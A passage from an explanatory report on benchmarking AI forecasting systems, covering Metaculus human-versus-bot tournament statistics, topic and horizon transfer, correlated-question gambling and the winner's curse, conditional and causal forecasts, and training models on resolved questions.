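The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points for summer. If the professionals were truly 5 points better, the test would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference (its statistical power). A gap of that size would matter, since it is slightly larger than the spring gap between the professionals' team and the top-ranked bot on its own.

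To argue for equality, a tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would count as negligible. One standard method then requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to fall within that margin. In spring the interval was about −4.3 to 1.8, so the teams would have counted as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with one of 3. In summer it was about −5.5 to 5.0, which extends just beyond even the 5-point margin, so the summer tournament is weaker evidence of equality even though its gap was smaller.

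Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of about −1.0 and a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 2. Both a modest human lead and a small AI lead remain plausible. If scores varied as much as they did in spring, narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 1,300 questions, compared with the 99 used in spring.

The bot team's score improved by about one point between spring and summer, but Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for the change, so it is not evidence that the bots were still catching up.

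The professionals won 64% of the individual questions in spring, which would be unlikely if each side had an even chance on every question. But a forecaster can win more often with worse forecasts. If events have a true probability of 0.7, someone who always says 0.75 beats someone who always says 0.70 each time the event happens, and so wins 70% of the time, even though 0.70 is the better forecast. The average scores were close because many of the bots' wins, though fewer, were larger.

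### Individuals and the size of the team

The choice of bots for the team can change the result of the comparison. In spring, the top-ranked bot scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Someone who reported only the second score could have concluded that people were still well ahead. Adding many weak bots adds errors that they share, which averaging can't cancel.

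Individual rankings were more favorable to the professionals. In spring, nine of the ten finished above every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Metaculus considers these rankings less rigorous than the team comparison because, with so many entrants, someone is more likely to be ranked too high or too low by luck. With 274 bots and ten people, a lucky score near the top is more likely to belong to a bot.

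In spring, nearly every professional beat every bot, even though the two teams were almost level. One likely reason is that the professionals could see one another's forecasts, so their individual forecasts already had some of the benefit of a team. Combining forecasts therefore helped the professionals less than it helped the bots, which worked separately.

The ranking method also mattered. Nine professionals beat every bot on total score, but not all nine did on average score. Metaculus ranks entrants by total score, which discourages them from answering a few questions and getting lucky. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions and came 15th, but its average score of 23.2 would have put it fifth, ahead of six professionals. That average is very uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35.

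### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems had a clearer win in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time one had won. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two people had finished ahead of the best AI system in the spring Cup.

The Cup is useful because people and bots answer current questions in the same contest. But the human entrants are self-selected and can use AI, and no entrant has to answer every question. De Neufville compares the results to exhibition matches. He works with Preseen, the company whose system came third in spring, so he has no obvious reason to understate the results.

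A Cup season also has only about fifty questions. On August 20, before the summer Cup ended, a bot led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588 and two more bots with 557 and 533. In Metaculus' spring bot tournament, the leading bots' scores had a standard deviation of about 37 points from question to question. If Cup scores vary as much, chance gives a fifty-question total a standard deviation of about 260 points, twice the gap between first and fifth place. This estimate is rough because the Cup uses a somewhat different score, but it suggests that the order of the leaders owed a lot to luck. The presence of several AI systems near the top is therefore better evidence of AI forecasting skill than the win itself.

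### Specialized systems and plain models

The systems that do well in these contests are usually specialized. Their developers combine one or more language models with their own search tools and forecasting methods. Metaculus also enters plain models, giving them its standard prompt and a summary of the news. Each model makes five forecasts, and Metaculus combines them into one.

In the spring Cup, the best-placed of these plain models, based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants. Only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the model was also 33rd among those, which put it in the lower half of regular entrants. Preseen's specialized system came third in the same contest, so how well "AI" did depends on which system is meant.

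In the bot tournaments, plain models used to match the specialized systems. One came first in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the next quarter. In spring 2026, the best plain model ranked only 18th of 173. Metaculus infers that developers have become much better at building systems around the models.

Some of the gap may come from newer models. The best plain entry used GPT-5.1, and Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season, while outside developers could upgrade theirs. Nine of the ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4. Settings also affect scores. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other plain models when set to reason at length and 4.6 on its standard setting, so anyone reporting a plain model's result has to give the setting as well as the version.

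Alexander estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialized systems, and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. To test that, Metaculus would need to give the newest models the same questions as the professionals, using its standard prompt, and score each model separately. If it also gave those models to the developers of specialized systems at the start of the season, the remaining gap between the specialized systems and the models alone would show how much the developers' added design contributes.

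## How far a forecasting score carries over to other questions

A benchmark score measures how well an agent forecasts one set of questions. People who want to use the agent usually have other questions, perhaps about a different subject, a more distant date or the effects of a decision.

### Topics

Security and defense made up 3,353 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's early pool, according to a breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reprint. Of these, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. These were about whether a country would have more events of some kind, such as riots, than in an average 30 days of the past year, or more than ten times as many. The pool had only 335 questions on politics and governance and 259 on science and technology.

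These counts overstate how much conflict data affects current scores. The leaderboard gives equal weight to questions from forecasting sites and questions that software generates from datasets, so ACLED's conflict data can determine at most half of an overall score. Epoch AI still lists ACLED among the sources, along with economic statistics and share prices. The organizers don't appear to have published a newer breakdown by topic.

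Good Judgment argues that questions built from data series suit AI systems because such questions come with a long history and clear base rates. A good score on them is weaker evidence of how well a system will forecast a question with no such history, such as whether a new coalition government will collapse.

Other benchmarks have more questions on other subjects. Sports accounted for 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions in the ForecastBench pool and three-quarters of the events in Prophet Arena's results. FutureSearch says the questions in Bench to the Future 2 are mostly about geopolitics, regulation and economics.

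Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared forecasting accuracy across topics. They gave four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction sites, 25 on each of six topics, all from January to July 2025. The models answered once from the question alone and once with up to ten news extracts from before the question opened. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

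| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

With so few questions per topic, most of these differences could be luck. Without news, the gap between geopolitics and finance is probably too large to be luck, but it may reflect the questions more than the models' skill. Many geopolitical questions are about whether something dramatic will happen soon. If the answer is usually No, a model can score well by always predicting No, and the results don't include a score for that strategy.

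The study's accuracy figures are safer to use than its Brier scores. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could have been at most (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 25 = 0.34. The researchers probably scored some of the model's confidence in No as a probability of Yes.

News can make a forecast worse, as it did on a question about whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news, the model correctly took MATS to be an academic program that opens applications every March. The news extracts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to No. FABENCH found the opposite on technology questions, where search helped most, but its agents chose their own searches and pages.

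An agent's calibration can also differ by subject. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, but the forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some important areas. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If events rated at 70% happen 80% of the time in politics and 60% of the time in sports, a test with equal numbers of each will show perfect calibration at 70%. Xu and colleagues list calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question as an unsolved problem for forecasting agents.

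People's forecasting records don't always carry over to other subjects either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, were among those who most underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, describes the reverse among people known for predicting AI. Most of the technical claims in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions, held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not.

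### Short and long horizons

Most benchmarks favor questions that resolve soon, because testers want results. FutureX's forecasts reach a week ahead, and Bench to the Future 2 covers less than three months. ForecastBench's dataset questions ask for forecasts at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and at one, three, five and ten years. But its first human comparison round was in July 2024, so that round's three-year forecasts won't resolve until July 2027 and its ten-year forecasts until 2034. Its scores on dataset questions don't yet measure accuracy more than a year ahead.

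Questions with distant deadlines can also give misleading results early on. Suppose a test asks whether each of 100 events will happen by the end of 2035, and each has a 30% chance. Six happen in the first two years, so those questions resolve as Yes, but none of the others can resolve as No until the end of 2035. At that point in the test, two years in, a forecaster who gave every event 90% has a Brier score of 0.01, while one who correctly said 30% has 0.49. Once all the questions have resolved, their expected scores are 0.57 and 0.21. ForecastBench reduced this problem on market questions by provisionally scoring forecasts against the crowd's forecast.

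A longer horizon doesn't always make a question harder. ForecastBench includes questions about whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date. In July, the answer is hard to predict for a week later, but almost certainly No for 180 days later, in January. To measure the effect of time itself, a tester has to ask about the same event repeatedly as it approaches.

The age of a model's training data has a separate effect. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, tested models on 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025. Accuracy fell gradually from month to month, and they attribute the decline to the later events being further in the future. But the models could read news up to one month before each question resolved, so the time between the latest news and the outcome was about the same in August as in May,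 while the models' training data was three months older.

This fits Zhang and Stadie's finding that four of five leading models did better on questions closer to their training cutoffs. The finding isn't conclusive, because each month had different questions and August had only 47. If the pattern is real, a score from the first months after a model's release will overstate how well it forecasts a year later, even if it has access to current news.

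### Many questions that depend on one event

Suppose a test has 100 questions about government policy, and an election with even odds will decide all of them. A known half of the events will happen if one party wins, and the other half will happen if it loses. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and scores 0.25 whoever wins. Another forecaster bets on one party and answers 100% or 0% throughout, scoring a perfect 0 if that party wins and 1, the worst possible score, if it loses. The second forecaster's average is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest score, but that forecaster still ranks first half the time.

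When one gambler backs each side, one of them always comes first. The winner's published score is 0, but its expected score on the next test of this kind is 0.5. The leader's score is likely to overstate its ability because choosing the best result selects for luck as well as skill, an effect known as the winner's curse. Using 100 questions does not reduce the effect here, because together they contain only as much information as one.

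Smaller gambles worsen the average score much less. A forecaster who gives 60% to the events that depend on its chosen party, and 40% to the others, scores 0.16 or 0.36. Its average of 0.26 is only slightly worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25, yet it also finishes ahead half the time.

The shared event may change the probability of each outcome without settling it. In an example by Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss determines whether every event in a set has a two-thirds or a one-third chance. A forecaster who always says two-thirds has an expected logarithmic score of −0.64 per question if the chance is two-thirds and −0.87 if it is one-third. Always saying 50% gives −0.69 in both cases. With enough questions, a forecaster who guesses the toss correctly will almost certainly beat one who honestly says 50%.

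Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. They don't know whether language models use such strategies, and point out that the models' forecasts may be too inconsistent to carry them out. But a ranking can reward overconfidence even when no agent is trying to exploit it. If dozens of agents have different political leanings, the result of an election will favor the forecasts of some of them, and one of those agents is likely to finish first.

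The proposed remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods. The forecast dates have to change too, because otherwise the same election could still be undecided in every period. In the example, a gambler who bets everything in each of four periods beats the honest forecaster's average only by being right all four times, a 1 in 16 chance. Small gambles are harder to detect. It would take about 400 periods for the expected gap between the 60% gambler and the honest forecaster to reach twice its standard error, though the gambler's forecasts are also only slightly worse than the honest forecaster's.

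Wilson reports that the professionals' team has led the bots in all six of Metaculus' seasons, three times by a statistically significant margin. Together, these results are better evidence of a human lead over the period than any single season, but the bots changed between seasons, so this isn't a repeated test of the same forecasters.

Shared causes also complicate the evidence about forecasts of AI progress. Alexander writes that, in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. He counts this among their failures. If AI improved faster than expected for one underlying reason, many such misses may come from a single mistake, and a long list of them would be weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it appears.

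### Which other forecasts can be scored

In his November 2026 research agenda, Alexander assumes that AI systems match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and asks how well they do on other kinds.

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. A tester can score the answer only if the condition is met. If a test has 1,000 questions whose conditions each have a 10% chance, the tester can score only about 100 of them. The tester also can't directly score the difference between the probability of a crash after a Democratic win and after a Republican win, because only one party will win.

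Forecasts about pairs of events avoid some of this waste. In ForecastBench's original design, described by Karger and colleagues, forecasters gave a probability for each of the four combinations of two events happening or not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 12% chance that both A and B happen, and a 28% chance that only A does. This implies a probability of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 30% for B if A happens. The tester can score the four probabilities whatever happens, although this rewards good forecasts of A as well as a good understanding of how A and B are related.

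About a year before Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to, who were preparing a new benchmark, thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. They would not say whether the systems were better than an average intelligent person. Several forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts, but customers can't yet assume that a good record on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones.

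A correct conditional forecast can give the wrong answer to a causal question, which is about what difference an event would make. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election, and the winner has no effect on it. If the economy is weak before the election, the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning, and the economy has a 70% chance of being weak a year later. If it is strong, those chances are 40% and 20%. The economy will then be weak a year after 53% of Democratic wins but only about 33% of Republican ones. Someone choosing how to vote could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the election result.

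The difference disappears if the forecaster compares only elections that began with the same economy. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but manageable for software. The method works only if the forecaster has included the factors that matter. Alexander says that at least one company is trying something similar, but that no studies have tested how well it works.

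Nobody can check the effect of one particular election, but researchers can score causal forecasts in simulated worlds or against the results of randomized experiments. For example, they can compare a forecast of how much a drug will lower average blood pressure relative to a placebo with the trial result. Skill at predicting trials may not carry over to elections, but it would at least be evidence that a model can predict real causal effects.

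Scores for long-range forecasts often arrive too late to help anyone choose an agent. In the meantime, testers can check whether forecasts contradict one another. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Chandak and colleagues used ten such checks on questions that resolve as late as 2028. They report that training reduced one measure of inconsistency by 44%, but their detailed table shows a reduction of only 15%. The table also shows that inconsistency between events and their opposites increased. Passing the checks is weak evidence of accuracy, since a forecaster who gives an event and its opposite 50% each is perfectly consistent.

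Forecasts of rare events have to be scored in large groups, because a single outcome is almost no evidence of whether the right probability was 1% or 2%. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% has an average Brier score just 0.0001 better than one who says 2%. It takes about 1,600 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error, and only about 16 of the events would happen. Telling 1% from 10% takes only about 20 questions. Benchmark users can therefore identify a forecaster who greatly exaggerates remote risks, but they will have difficulty telling two reasonably careful ones apart. They need even more data when the disasters have a common cause, such as bank failures in a financial crisis.

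### Training on past outcomes

Developers can use resolved questions to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, and the training program adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A model can improve its training score by forecasting better, but also by remembering what happened or by spotting clues in the questions.

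Training on one event can also reveal the outcome of an earlier one, as an election result reveals who won the primary. Putting the questions in date order would prevent this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model would then always have been trained on what happened just before each event, so it would practice only short-range forecasting.

Forecasting questions can reveal their own answers, as many did while Chandak and colleagues were building the training set OpenForesight. A language model wrote about 745,000 open-ended questions from 248,000 news articles, each asking for a short answer, usually the name of a person or place. A second model checked the questions and kept the best one from each article. Over 40% of these contained the answer. About 52,000 questions remained after further rewriting and filtering.

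The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse, probably because it learned to look for giveaways that the test questions didn't have. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, likewise concludes that models learn shortcuts from unfiltered questions. Training on the same number of questions with the giveaways removed improved the model, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

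A model can memorize events even when giveaways are removed. The training questions resolved between January 2024 and April 2025. Qwen3's developer doesn't state a training cutoff, and the model usually gave its cutoff as October 2023 or June 2024. Some of the answers may already have been in its training data, in which case training on these questions rewarded recall.

The researchers found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order. This might mean that knowing later events gave the model little help in predicting earlier ones, but the comparison was a weak test of that if it went through the questions more than once. After the first pass, the model has already trained on the later questions, even in date order. The final training run made five passes.

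The test on later events is stronger evidence that the model learned something about forecasting. The 302 test questions all resolved after the training period and came from different news outlets. The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, gave probabilities that scored better than those of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Some of its improvement may have come from learning recent facts, such as who held which office in early 2025, but those facts can't easily explain why its calibration also improved on general science and knowledge tests.

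The advantage did not carry over to every kind of question. GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better than OpenForecaster-8B on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. In a smaller experiment, training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's yes-or-no forecasts, and training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with open-ended ones. The final training set therefore included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The training questions and the main test questions also came from news articles, which cover events that happened more than events that didn't, and sometimes report them late.

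*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training on known outcomes by having agents forecast events that haven't happened yet. Each evening, the agents search the web and forecast about 500 events due the next day. The system saves their steps, looks up the outcomes a day later, and then updates the models. After eight days of training, three small models had improved on a common set of 500 questions, across most subjects. They also did better on multiple-choice and numeric questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no ones. This transfer was broader than in the OpenForesight experiment, perhaps because the agents also practiced searching.

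This method trains agents only on questions about the next day, so it can't show whether they have become better at forecasting the next year. The system discarded an average of 36% of the questions because it couldn't find an answer in time. Some of these questions were about events that had been postponed or canceled, so the agents probably saw too few delays in training. The agents could also visit prediction markets and betting sites, and may have learned to find and copy the odds. Testing the trained agents on longer-range questions with those sites blocked would show how much of the improvement remains.
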